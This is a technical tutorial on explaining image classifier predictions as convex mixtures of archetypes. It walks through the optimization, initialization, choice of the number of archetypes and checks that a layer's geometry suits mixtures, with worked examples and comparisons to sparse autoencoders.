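# Explaining image classifications as mixtures of archetypes, with real images as examples

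## What an archetype explanation of an image says

An archetype explanation describes how an image classifier represents one image. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "heron" or "gull". To choose the class, the program computes long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person. An archetype explanation describes one of those lists as a mixture of a few extreme types, called archetypes. For example, an image might be roughly 60% one archetype, 30% a second and 10% a third. Archetypes are also lists of numbers, so each is shown with real photographs that give the reader an idea of what it represents.

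### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. A digit in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwriting, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 brightness values. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, in proportions learned during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a chosen layer produces for an image is the image's latent representation at that layer. This list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so images with similar lists lie close together.

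An archetype explanation always belongs to one layer of the network, and different layers encode different features. *The Polytopal Neural Network* (Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which early layers encode colour and texture and deeper layers encode whole objects. An explanation at an early layer may therefore place a photograph of a heron near other grey images, while one at a late layer may place it near other birds.

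The last step turns a latent representation into class scores, one for each class. In *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) write the classifier as a function g, which maps an image x to its latent representation h = g(x), followed by a linear map, which turns h into the scores. "Linear" means that each score is a weighted sum of the entries of h, possibly plus a constant. A further function, typically the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the image only through h, so a good description of h covers everything about the image that can affect the prediction.

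### Mixtures and the triangle

A convex combination, or mixture, of points is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. The mixtures of two points fill the line segment between them, and the mixtures of three points fill a triangle. The set of all mixtures of some points is their convex hull. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

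Archetypal analysis looks for a small number K of points, called archetypes, whose mixtures come as close as possible to all the data. The convex hull of the archetypes is the polytope (a triangle, when K is three). Each archetype must itself be a mixture of data points, which here are the latent representations of real images. *Archetypal Analysis* (Cutler and Breiman, 1994) shows why this condition is useful with six head measurements of 200 Swiss soldiers, which the army had collected to design face masks. Principal component analysis, the usual way of finding the main patterns in such data, gave patterns that matched no possible head. In some of them, the distance between two points on the head was negative, which cannot happen in an average of real heads.

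In *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*, Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025) fitted three archetypes directly to the 784 pixel values of the MNIST images of the digit 9. The archetypes are a narrow, straight 9, a narrow, sloped 9, and a wide, straight 9, and they form the corners of a triangle. Every other 9 lies somewhere on the triangle, and its position shows how much of each archetype it contains.

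The arithmetic is simple in two dimensions. Suppose that the archetypes of some layer lie at a₁ = (0, 0), a₂ = (10, 0) and a₃ = (0, 10), and that an image has the latent representation h = (3, 1). This point lies inside the triangle, and exactly one set of weights produces it:

(3, 1) = 0.6 · (0, 0) + 0.3 · (10, 0) + 0.1 · (0, 10)

The weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the image's simplex coordinates. An image with a weight of 1 on one archetype sits at that archetype's corner, one with a weight of 0 on an archetype sits on the side opposite that archetype's corner, and one with equal weights sits at the centre.

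Now take a second image at (3, −2), just below the triangle. No mixture of the archetypes equals this point. The closest mixture is (3, 0), with weights 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The difference between the image and this mixture, (0, −2), is called the residual, and its length is 2. A reader who has only the weights cannot tell the second image from one exactly at (3, 0), so the explanation should also give the residual's length. In a real network, a latent representation may have hundreds of dimensions, while a triangle has only two, so nearly every image has a residual.

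The contents of the residual can matter a good deal. Cutler and Breiman also analysed nine measurements of weather and air quality for each of 330 days in the Los Angeles Basin. They focused on three archetypal days, the first of which was a typical hot summer day with more ozone than 92 percent of the days on record. They then predicted each measurement from a day's three weights alone. The predictions accounted for 85 percent of the variation in ozone between days, but only 37 percent of the variation in visibility. A mixture of image archetypes can likewise keep one property of the latent representation and lose another.

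### Extremes and averages

Averages are a more familiar way to summarize data. K-means clustering, for instance, divides the data into groups and represents each group by its mean, the cluster centre. Alcacer and colleagues point out that cluster centres lie in the interior of the data, while archetypes lie on the boundary of the convex hull. The exception is K = 1, where the best single archetype is the mean of all the data. A cluster centre among the 9s would resemble many ordinary 9s, while the archetype at the narrow, sloped corner is narrower and more sloped than most handwritten 9s.

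k-means assigns each image only to its nearest centre, so a tiny change in the latent representation of an image halfway between two groups can move it from one to the other. Archetypal analysis gives the same image a weight of about 0.5 on each of two archetypes, and a tiny change alters those weights only slightly.

Whether centres or archetypes are better representatives depends on the purpose. Wedenborg and colleagues grant that centres work well for typical instances, but argue that archetypes show the different directions in which images vary, which averaging can hide. They also cite psychological evidence that people who learn categories by contrast tend to favour exaggerated, idealized members of each category. This evidence is a reason to test archetypes with human readers, but it does not show that archetypes help readers understand a classifier better. Cutler and Breiman warn that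 the positions of archetypes are sensitive to outliers, so a few odd images (a batch of overexposed photographs, for example) could define a corner of the polytope. Averages mostly avoid this problem.

### One explanation in full

An archetype is usually a blend of several latent representations, and there may be no image whose representation is exactly that blend. An exemplar is a real image that illustrates the archetype. The following invented example has all the parts of a complete explanation. A classifier has labelled a photograph "heron", and someone has computed three archetypes for the classifier's last layer before the class scores.

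| Archetype | Weight | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | A stork in a marsh; a flamingo in a lagoon |
| 2 | 0.3 | A gull against a pale sky; a pigeon on a ledge under cloud |
| 3 | 0.1 | A reed bed at the edge of a lake; a field of tall grass |

The residual, shown below the table, is small here compared with the distances between the archetypes. Wedenborg and colleagues use much the same layout for explanations of PathMNIST, a set of small pathology images. They use ten archetypes, give the weights as numbers and illustrate each archetype with the two training images nearest to it.

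The table means that the latent representation of the photograph lies close to the point 0.6 a₁ + 0.3 a₂ + 0.1 a₃, and that the latent representations of the stork and the flamingo lie near a₁. Anyone with access to the network can check both claims by computing the distances. The table may also give a reader reason to investigate the classifier. For example, if the photograph had a weight of 0.6 on the third archetype, whose exemplars contain no birds, the reader would want to know whether the classifier recognizes herons by the reeds around them.

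The table does not show whether the bird's legs, its beak or the water produced the weight of 0.6. The weights describe the latent representation h as a whole, and h no longer has the spatial layout of the image. Finding out which region of the photograph mattered requires a different kind of method that assigns scores to pixels or regions.

The reader also doesn't learn which feature the exemplars have in common. The stork and the flamingo share long legs, shallow water, a low horizon and a reflection. Having a second exemplar helps a little, since the stork is white and the flamingo pink, so the shared feature is probably not plumage colour, but several other candidates remain. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) documents this problem in ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing patches of it with stored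 example patches. In one case, a person would naturally have assumed that two patches matched because both were green. Measuring the influence of each visual property showed that the match depended on texture, contrast and shape, and that hue was unimportant. ProtoPNet does not use archetypes, but archetype explanations have the same problem, because in both cases a person has to guess from pictures why two lists of numbers are close.

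The weights can be mistaken for class probabilities because they are non-negative and sum to one. Alcacer and colleagues say that one can interpret them probabilistically, but they would then measure membership in an archetype rather than in a class. A weight of 0.6 on the first archetype does not mean there is a 60 percent chance that the photograph shows a heron, or that it shows a stork. An archetype need not correspond to any class, as the reed bed shows.

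The photograph's weight of 0.6 also depends on the layer and on K. Cutler and Breiman note that archetypes do not nest. When an analyst moves from three archetypes to four, the first three can change, and so can the photograph's weights on them. Two archetype explanations of the same prediction may therefore differ and both accurately describe h.

### Local or global, post hoc or intrinsic

Researchers classify explanations of machine learning models in two ways, and archetype explanations fall on both sides of each distinction. One distinction is between local explanations, which concern a single input, and global explanations, which concern structure that many inputs share. The weights in the heron table are local, while the three archetypes and their exemplars are global because the classifier's images are all described with the same three at that layer. A reader who has studied the archetypes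 needs only a new row of weights for the next photograph.

The other distinction is when the explanation is made. A post hoc explanation is made by analyzing the network after training, without changing it. In an intrinsic explanation, as Wedenborg and colleagues define it, the components of the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. The textbook chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* uses "intrinsic" in an older, narrower sense, only for models that people can follow because their structure is simple, such as short decision trees. A deep network with archetypes inside it would hardly qualify.

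If the heron's explanation is post hoc, the classifier computed its scores from h itself, including the residual, and never used the mixture. The mixture then only approximates h, and the part it leaves out may have decided the class. If the explanation is intrinsic, the network discarded the residual and computed its scores from the mixture, so the weights fully describe what the later layers received. This removes one source of error, but the reader still has to guess what the exemplars have in common.

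### Origins

Cutler and Breiman developed archetypal analysis from the problem of choosing which days to simulate with computer models of ozone in the lower atmosphere. The models, funded by the United States Environmental Protection Agency, took up to 24 hours to simulate 24 hours of weather, so a typical project could cover only a few days. Wynen, Schmid and Mairal (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Artistic Styles with Archetypal Style Analysis*, applied the method to the inner layers of a network trained for image classification, but they studied the style of paintings and did not try to explain the network's predictions. In 2021, Crabbé and colleagues introduced SimplEx, which explains a prediction as a mixture of examples that the user selects. In January 2026, Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues, in *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis*,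 replaced the user's selection with archetypes computed from the layers of trained classifiers. In the later Polytopal Neural Network, each constrained layer passes the mixture of archetypes to the next layer in place of the original latent representation.

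## Extracting archetypes from a layer of the classifier

Extracting archetypes requires a trained classifier and a large set of images. An analyst picks one layer, runs every image through the network and records the layer's output vector for each. An optimization over these vectors then gives the archetypes, without using the images' class labels.

### Choosing the layer, and whole images or patches

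The last layer before the class scores is the natural choice for explaining a predicted class, because each score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. To learn how the network computes those activations, an analyst must repeat the procedure at earlier layers.

Many layers produce a grid of vectors for each image, so the analyst must also decide what counts as one data point. A convolutional network keeps one vector for each region of the image, and a vision transformer keeps one for each of the square patches it cuts the image into. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of network in *Archetypal SAE*. The convolutional network ConvNeXt produced 7 × 7 = 49 vectors per image, and the transformer DINOv2 produced 14 × 14 = 196. For the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard training collection, that makes more than 60 million vectors from ConvNeXt and more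 than 250 million from DINOv2.

The simplest option is to average the grid into one vector per image, which is called pooling. The data set is then much smaller, and the weights describe the image as a whole. The alternative is to treat every patch as a data point with its own weights. In a photograph of a heron, the patches on the bird might lie near one archetype and the patches on the water near another, so patch weights keep some of the spatial information that pooling discards. However, this approach takes much more computation, and its archetypes represent kinds of patch instead of kinds of image.

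Patch weights can also be averaged to get weights for the whole image. If every patch is a mixture of the same archetypes, the average of the patches is also a mixture of them, with the averaged weights. Wedenborg and colleagues use this in the Polytopal Neural Network, where all patches share one polytope. For example, if an image has two patches with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the whole image has weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Two patches that both had weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would give the same result, so the image's weights don't show how the patches differ.

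### Collecting and scaling the representations

The analyst stacks the recorded vectors into a matrix X with N rows, one per image, and M columns, one per entry of the latent representation. The choice of images matters because every archetype is a mixture of them. For example, a collection without night scenes cannot yield a night-time archetype, even if the classifier represents such scenes distinctively.

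Alcacer and colleagues note that subtracting the mean vector from every row of X, or multiplying the whole matrix by one number, does not change the best weights. Because the weights of a mixture sum to one, subtracting a vector from every archetype subtracts the same vector from every mixture, and the residuals stay the same. Multiplying everything by three triples every residual, so the mixture that was closest before is still the closest.

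Rescaling each column separately changes the result. Fel and colleagues standardized their data, giving every column a mean of zero and the same spread. For example, in a triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), an image at (9, 5) lies beyond the sloping side. The closest mixture is (7, 3), with weights 0, 0.7 and 0.3. If the analyst doubles the second column, the weights become 0, 0.58 and 0.42. An image inside the triangle would keep its weights, because a mixture reproduces it exactly on any scale. However, the archetypes themselves may move when the analyst fits them again.

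If the columns are not standardized, those that vary most dominate the distances, whereas standardizing them makes a column that hardly varies count as much as any other. Neither choice is the correct one, and the classifier's learned weights for the columns may not match either.

Layer normalization goes further by rescaling each vector separately, subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Wedenborg and colleagues apply it to the patches of pretrained networks before fitting the polytope. A faint response and a strong response with the same pattern then become the same point. The weights describe only the normalized vectors, because a mixture of normalized vectors is generally not the normalized form of the same mixture of the originals. Standardizing columns avoids this problem because the resulting weights also define a valid mixture in the original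 units.

### The optimization problem

Archetypal analysis looks for two matrices, S and C, that

minimize ‖X − SCX‖²

subject to two conditions: every entry of S and C is at least zero, and every row sums to one.

The matrix C has K rows and N columns. Each row gives the proportion of each image in one archetype. A row with 0.7 under one image, 0.3 under another and zeros elsewhere describes an archetype that is 70% the first image and 30% the second. Multiplying C by X gives the archetypes, A = CX.

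The matrix S has N rows and K columns. Each row holds the simplex coordinates of one image, so the matching row of SCX is the mixture of archetypes that approximates that image. The rows of X − SCX are the residuals. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all entries, so the objective is the sum of the squared lengths of the residuals. With 10,000 images, 512 entries per image and ten archetypes, X has about five million entries, while S and C have 100,000 each.

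Most entries of C normally end up at zero, so each archetype blends only a few images, which an analyst can list and look at. Chen, Mairal and Harchaoui (2014) explain in *Fast and Robust Archetypal Analysis for Representation Learning* that requiring non-negative weights to sum to one favours such sparse solutions.

Using every corner of the data's convex hull as an archetype would avoid the optimization, but it fails in high dimensions. Mørup and Hansen (2010) explain in *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning* that the expected number of data points at the corners grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, a large share of the images could be corners, and a list of them would summarize nothing. Fixing K at a small number forces the method to find the few corners that account for most of the data.

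### Why the problem is not convex

An optimization problem is convex when the average of any two solutions never has an error above the average of their errors. Convex problems have no poor local minima, so a method that keeps reducing the error reaches the best solution. The archetypal problem is not convex because S and C are multiplied together.

For example, suppose two images have the single numbers 0 and 10 as their latent representations, and K is two. Placing one archetype at 0 and the other at 10 gives an error of zero, whichever comes first. Averaging the versions of C for the two orders puts both archetypes at 5, which raises the error to 25 + 25 = 50.

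Changing the order of the archetypes does not change the explanation. Many related methods have a more serious ambiguity, in which the components can be rotated and still fit the data equally well. Mørup and Hansen prove that this model avoids it, assuming that each archetype draws on at least one image that no other archetype uses. They add that an algorithm may still miss the best solution because it can stop at a local minimum, where no small change to the archetypes improves the fit but a quite different set would fit better.

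### Alternating updates

With C fixed, finding the best S is a convex problem, and the reverse is also true. The standard algorithm therefore alternates between them:

1. Hold the archetypes fixed and compute the best weights for each image.
2. Hold the weights fixed and improve the archetypes one at a time.
3. Repeat until the error stops falling.

The weights in the first step are those of the closest mixture. In the second step, an archetype moves towards the images that it represents badly. If archetype k is at aₖ, image n has a weight of sₙₖ on it, and the image's residual is rₙ, the target for the archetype is

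tₖ = aₖ + (Σₙ sₙₖ rₙ) / (Σₙ sₙₖ²)

The new archetype is the mixture of images closest to this target. Images with both a large weight and a large residual influence it most. If the target lies outside the convex hull of the data, the new archetype is the closest point on the hull's boundary.

Suppose three images have the latent representations 0, 4 and 10, and the two archetypes start at 4 and 10. The images at 4 and 10 fit perfectly. The image at 0 gets a weight of 1 on the first archetype and has a residual of −4, so the error is 16. The images at 0 and 4 both have a weight of 1 on the first archetype, so its target is 4 + (−4 + 0)/(1 + 1) = 2. After this move, the image at 4 becomes a mixture of 2 and 10 with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and the error falls to 4. The next update takes the first archetype to 0.72 and the error to about 0.5. The second archetype stays at 10, because the data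 end there. Within a few rounds the first archetype is almost at 0, the other end of the data.

No step can increase the error. Chen and colleagues note that the procedure converges to a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement, but that point may be only a local minimum. They ran 100 rounds in every experiment and report that this gave good results.

### Where to start

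The outcome depends on the starting points, so the analyst should choose ones near the edge of the data. Mørup and Hansen's FurthestSum procedure picks one data point at random, then repeatedly adds the point with the largest total distance to those already chosen. At the end, it discards the random first point and picks a replacement by the same rule.

For example, if K is three and the four images are at (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (3, 1), FurthestSum might start by randomly choosing (3, 1), which lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. It then chooses the image furthest from (3, 1), which is (0, 10), at a distance of about 9.5. Next it chooses (10, 0), whose distances to the first two sum to about 21.2, compared with 13.2 for (0, 0). It then drops (3, 1) and replaces it with (0, 0), which has the largest total distance to (0, 10) and (10, 0), at 20. The procedure has now found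 all three corners.

Mørup and Hansen prove more generally that every point the rule chooses is a corner of the convex hull of the points not yet chosen, because an interior point is a mixture of other points, at least one of which has a larger total distance. A related rule from clustering, FurthestFirst, picks the point whose nearest chosen neighbour is furthest away. That spreads the choices evenly over the whole data set, which suits cluster centres better than archetypes.

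Alcacer and colleagues warn that starting points chosen in this way can still be redundant. They also describe a newer alternative, AA++, which chooses each further point at random, with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the convex hull of the points already chosen. Points already in the hull are therefore never chosen. Both methods involve chance, so an analyst can run either one several times and keep the solution with the lowest error.

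### Solving the updates efficiently

The expensive part of each round is finding the mixture of images closest to an archetype's target, since there may be tens of thousands of images to choose from. Chen and colleagues use an active-set method, which exploits the fact that the best mixture contains only a few of them. The active set is the list of images that currently have a weight above zero, and it starts with a single image. The method then works as follows:

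1. Find the best weights for the images in the active set. The weights must sum to one, but at this stage they may be negative.
2. Move from the current weights towards these new ones. If a weight reaches zero on the way, stop there and drop that image from the set.
3. When no move within the set reduces the distance to the target, check the images outside it. Add the one that promises the steepest decrease, or finish if none would help.

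The update is a convex problem, so the final mixture is its exact optimum. The number of steps can grow exponentially in theory, but Chen and colleagues found it small in practice. In their experiments, the method was faster and more accurate than the alternatives they considered, including Cutler and Breiman's penalty approach. The same solver computes an image's weights on the archetypes, which is a much smaller problem.

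For large data sets, Alcacer and colleagues recommend gradient methods, such as the one Mørup and Hansen describe. Each step moves all the weights at once slightly in the direction that lowers the error, sets negative weights to zero and rescales each row to sum to one. The computation per step grows only in proportion to N, M and K, but the method needs many more steps.

Even this is not enough for a data set of patches, because with 250 million patches and ten archetypes, C would have 2.5 billion entries. Mørup and Hansen suggest using FurthestSum to choose a limited number of candidate points and making each archetype a mixture of only those points. S still covers all the data, so every patch influences the archetypes' positions.

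### Outliers

Cutler and Breiman's warning about outliers follows from the squared error. An image with a residual of length 20 adds 400 to the objective, as much as 400 images with residuals of length 1. Moving an archetype to one odd image can therefore greatly reduce the objective.

Chen and colleagues replace the square with the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small residuals and only linearly for large ones. For a residual of length u and a chosen threshold ε, it is

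h(u) = u²/(2ε) + ε/2 if u ≤ ε, and h(u) = u if u > ε

With ε = 1, the image with the residual of 20 contributes 20, and an image with a residual of 1 contributes 1. The odd image now counts as much as 20 ordinary ones instead of 400.

The algorithm needs only a small change. After computing an image's mixture, it gives the image an importance of 1/w, where w is the length of the residual or ε, whichever is larger. The next update of the archetypes multiplies the image's squared residual by this importance. Alcacer and colleagues also mention the Tukey bisquare loss, which is less affected by extreme outliers.

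This remedy does not help when an archetype already sits on an outlier, because the outlier then has no residual and keeps its full importance. FurthestSum selects distant points, so it can easily create this situation at the start. A simple precaution is to look at the images with large entries in C, since no loss function can distinguish a flawed photograph from a good example of a rare class. If one overexposed photograph makes up nearly all of an archetype, the analyst can remove it and fit again. An archetype built on a good example of a rare class may be worth keeping, and a robust fit would make it harder to find.

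### Choosing the number of archetypes

There is no agreed rule for choosing K, and Alcacer and colleagues call the choice unclear. The usual starting point is the share of the variation that the mixtures reproduce:

explained variance = 1 − ‖X − SCX‖² / ‖X − X̄‖²

Every row of X̄ is the mean of the data, which is also the best single archetype, so the explained variance is zero at K = 1. It rises as K grows, and the analyst plots it against K and looks for where the curve flattens. Adding an archetype cannot make the best solution worse, so if the curve dips, at least one run has stopped in a poor local minimum, and the analyst should repeat that run from other starting points.

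Data held back from the fit give a stricter test. Mørup and Hansen removed 10% of a large collection of film ratings and measured how well models with different numbers of archetypes predicted the missing ratings. They illustrated the viewers' tastes with a 25-archetype model that had the lowest validation error. For a classifier, the analyst would fit the archetypes to some of the images and compute the residuals of the others.

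Two runs with different random starts may fit the data equally well but produce different archetypes, and an image would then have two different explanations. Explained variance does not measure whether the archetypes are reproducible, so the analyst should repeat the fit at each K and measure how well the runs agree.

Fel and colleagues compare two runs by pairing up their components and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For archetypes a₁, …, a_K from one run and b₁, …, b_K from another, a version of their measure is

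agreement = max over π of (1/K) Σₖ cos(aₖ − m, b_π(k) − m)

Here m is the mean of the data, and π pairs each archetype in the first run with a different one in the second. The pairing is necessary because the order of the archetypes is arbitrary. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying all 3,628,800 that are possible with ten archetypes. Without subtracting the mean, even unrelated archetypes would seem to agree, because many layers produce only non-negative numbers and so all their vectors point in roughly similar directions.

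Suppose that the three pairs from two runs have cosines of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.41. The agreement is their average, 0.78, but two archetypes are nearly the same in both runs and the third is not, so the individual cosines are worth reporting. The measure also ignores length, so two archetypes in the same direction from the mean count as identical even if one is twice as far from it. It is also useful to compare the weights that the two runs give to the same images, since the reader of an explanation sees these weights.

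The following invented figures show how the two criteria work together.

| K | Explained variance | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 48% | 0.99 |
| 8 | 66% | 0.96 |
| 12 | 71% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 77% | 0.61 |

Eight archetypes is a reasonable choice here, because going to 12 adds only five percentage points of explained variance and makes the archetypes much less reproducible. Choosing K by agreement alone would give two archetypes, which describe the images badly, while choosing it by explained variance alone would give 20, many of which would change in the next run. A small K also makes an explanation easier to read, since with two exemplars for each archetype, eight archetypes require 16 images and 20 require 40.

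K also has an upper limit of M + 1 in a space of M dimensions. Above that limit, an image inside the polytope can have several sets of weights that fit equally well. Alcacer and colleagues show this with four archetypes in a plane, where the weights of a central point depend on which algorithm computes them. The limit rarely matters for a layer with hundreds of dimensions, but it can matter if the analyst first compresses the data to a few dimensions.

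### Evidence from trained classifiers

The most direct evidence about archetypes in image classifiers comes from the January 2026 study by Wedenborg and colleagues, which covers convolutional networks and vision transformers on several classification tasks. The researchers claim that the archetypes are robust and independent of the dataset, and that they show intuitively how a network transforms information from one layer to the next. In the later Polytopal Neural Network, largely the same researchers say the study confirmed that stable archetypes exist in pretrained networks, but this is their interpretation of their own work rather than an independent replication.

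The archetypes cannot be exactly independent of the dataset, because each one lies in the convex hull of the collected data, and a different collection has a different hull. Independence would be valuable because the archetypes would then describe the layer and not just the images collected. The claim of independence makes sense as an empirical one, meaning that the archetypes come out much the same for the networks and image sets in question. Someone using another classifier can check this by extracting archetypes from the same layer with two separate sets of images and computing their agreement.

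A sparse autoencoder, a related method, is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and describes each latent representation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers use the dictionary entries as candidates for the concepts that the network being studied has learned. Fel and colleagues trained each type of autoencoder four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. For TopK, a common type, the agreement between dictionaries for DINOv2 was only 0.542. They saw a similar pattern when they altered 5% or 10% of the data.

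They interpret a value near 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts reappear in a second run and the rest are new. The average alone does not show this, because a dictionary in which every entry had a cosine of about 0.5 with its partner would get the same score. In either case, an explanation that relies on a particular entry might not hold after retraining.

Their remedy, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, borrows one half of archetypal analysis by requiring every dictionary entry to be a mixture of data points. Using all the patches would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means. In the relaxed version, each entry may also lie a small distance outside the convex hull of these centres, which lets the autoencoder reconstruct the data about as well as an unconstrained one.

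The table gives their results for DINOv2 with dictionaries of 2,000 entries. It includes two variants of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), an older family of methods that also describes data as sums with non-negative weights. R² is the share of the variation in the representations that each method reproduces.

| Method | Dictionary entries | R² | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | Unrestricted | 89.5% | 0.542 |
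| Semi-NMF | Unrestricted | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | Mixtures of data points | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | Close to mixtures of cluster centres | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Anchoring the dictionary in the data raised the agreement between runs from 0.542 to 0.927 with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Semi-NMF's dictionary is stable without this anchoring, but it reproduces far less of the data. Part of the gain may come from the starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, each dictionary entry starts on a cluster centre, so two runs that use the same centres would begin with the same dictionary. This could make them agree more even without anchoring.

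The result supports archetypal analysis only indirectly, because a dictionary of 2,000 entries is very different from a set of ten archetypes, and the entries need not be extreme. Alcacer and colleagues point out that the constraint limits where the entries may lie but does not push them outwards, and that the entries are built from cluster centres, which are averages.

The weights also differ. A sparse autoencoder's weights, called codes, are non-negative but do not have to sum to one, so they are not simplex coordinates. For example, if the dictionary is the three corners of the triangle and an image lies well outside the triangle at (6, 12), codes of 0.6 on (10, 0) and 1.2 on (0, 10) reproduce the image exactly. These codes sum to 1.8, so they are not shares of a whole. Archetypal analysis would give the same image weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on those two corners, with a residual of length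 5.7.

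## Checking that a convex mixture suits the layer

Archetypal analysis returns K archetypes and a set of weights for every image, whatever the shape of the data. A reader can interpret the weights as proportions only if the layer's geometry suits a convex mixture, so an analyst has to check each layer separately.

### The straight-line assumption

Suppose a photograph has a weight of 0.5 on an archetype whose exemplars are storks and 0.5 on one whose exemplars are reed beds. Its closest mixture is the point halfway between the two archetypes. A reader will take this point to represent something intermediate, such as a stork among reeds, and will expect points nearer the stork archetype to represent more stork and fewer reeds. The explanation therefore depends on the straight line between two archetypes passing through latent representations that the network would produce for intermediate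 images.

Raw pixels break this assumption. Averaging a picture of a heart on the left with one of a heart on the right gives two faint hearts, not one heart in the middle. Van Dijk, Tong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks* that shifting or stretching a shape is a simple operation on the image but a nonlinear one on the pixel values. A classifier's layers may make such variation linear, but training does not guarantee it.

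### Curved and hollow data

If a layer encodes the viewing angle of a toy car photographed on a turntable, the latent representations could form a ring with a radius of 10 and no images inside it. With two archetypes, the best solution places them on opposite sides of the ring, for instance at the front and rear views. The left and right side views then both have weights of 0.5 and 0.5, although no two images are farther apart.

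With three archetypes, the best solution is a triangle with its corners evenly spaced around the ring. It explains 87% of the variance, but the mixture with equal weights is the centre of the ring, which is at a distance of 10 from every image and corresponds to no view of the car. Six archetypes would raise the explained variance to 99%, but there would still be no images near the centre.

Repeated runs would expose this particular failure, because the triangle fits equally well at any rotation, so different runs produce different archetypes. But data with distinct corners can also be curved, and then the runs may agree on the wrong answer. In *Deep Archetypal Analysis* (2019), Keller, Samarin and colleagues generated 10,000 points in eight dimensions as noisy mixtures of three known archetypes. Ordinary archetypal analysis, which they call linear, recovered all three almost exactly. They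 then applied the exponential function to one dimension. This bends the triangle but keeps the values in that dimension in the same order, so the same points should still count as extreme. The method could no longer find the true archetypes, and it needed at least five to fit the data about as well as before. The two additional archetypes follow the bend, and Keller and colleagues argue that interpreting them as extremes would be counter-intuitive.

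The harm done by curvature depends on how strong it is. Van Dijk and colleagues projected 2,000 points from a triangle onto spheres with radii from 1,000, where the triangle is almost flat, down to 0.75. All the methods they compared found the corners on the large spheres. As the radius shrank, every method that used the data as given, or after a fixed transformation, failed.

### Checks on a real layer

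The average residual can be low even when the archetypes describe one class badly. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 images belong to common classes and 50 to a rare one, and that the mean squared distance from the centre of the data is 100 for both groups. If the mean squared residual is 20 for the common classes and 90 for the rare class, the explained variance is 76.5% overall but only 10% for the rare class. Explanations of images from that class would be nearly useless, so the analyst should compute the explained variance for each class.

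How residual length varies across the polytope also helps show whether the data are curved. Residuals are short near the corners and long between them if the data are curved, but about the same length everywhere if the archetypes leave out only random variation. On the ring with three archetypes, the residual length grows from 0 at an archetype to 5 halfway to the next one. Residuals caused by curvature also point in similar directions for neighbouring images, whereas random ones cancel out when averaged.

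The explained variance of the best K archetypes lies between that of k-means with K clusters and that of principal component analysis with K − 1 components, so these two methods give a range for judging the fit. K-means gives the lower bound because each cluster centre is an average of images, as an archetype can be, and assigning an image to one centre is a mixture with a single weight of 1. Principal component analysis gives the upper bound because all mixtures of K points lie in a flat space of K − 1 dimensions, and it finds the flat space of that size closest to the data. The table shows the explained variance for three simple shapes in a plane, with K = 3.

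| Shape of the data | 3 cluster centres | 3 archetypes | 2 principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tight clusters | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Evenly filled triangle | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Ring | 68% | 87% | 100% |

When the data form tight clusters, mixing adds nothing, and cluster centres give a simpler description. This is a real possibility in the last layers of a classifier, because training pushes the classes apart. Keller, Samarin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Extremal Representations with Deep Archetypal Analysis*, also consider clustering more natural when there is reason to presume clusters. When the data fill a triangle, archetypes capture everything that a two-dimensional flat space can. If archetypes do worse than cluster centres, the run stopped in a poor local minimum.

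The ring also shows the limits of this comparison, because archetypes clearly beat cluster centres there even though the middle is empty. The analyst should therefore count the images that have both mixed weights and a short residual. On the ring, every image with mixed weights has a long residual. The analyst should then look at the photographs whose latent representations are closest to the midpoint of two archetypes. For the stork and reed-bed archetypes, the assumption holds up along that line if these photographs show storks among reeds, but not if they show cats.

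In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, a midpoint can be far from all real images even if the layer is suitable, because averaging cancels many of the idiosyncrasies of individual latent representations. Measuring distances only within the flat space that contains the polytope removes most of this effect. However, these distances can miss a curve in the data, just as a bowl can look filled when seen from above, so the analyst still needs the residuals to detect it.

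### The case for mixtures in vision transformers

There is also a theoretical reason to expect mixtures in some networks. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. The version they used turns an image into 261 vectors of 768 numbers each, called tokens. Most tokens represent one patch of the image. The researchers propose that each token is a sum of several mixtures, each with its own group of archetypes. The token for a patch of rabbit might be the sum of a mixture of animal types, a mixture of positions in the image and a mixture of depths:

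x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is archetype j of group i, and the weights zᵢⱼ are non-negative and sum to one within each group. Only a few groups contribute to any one token. The proposal is called the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis because the Minkowski sum of several sets is the set of all sums of one point from each. For example, the Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment is a rectangle. Ordinary archetypal analysis is the special case with a single group.

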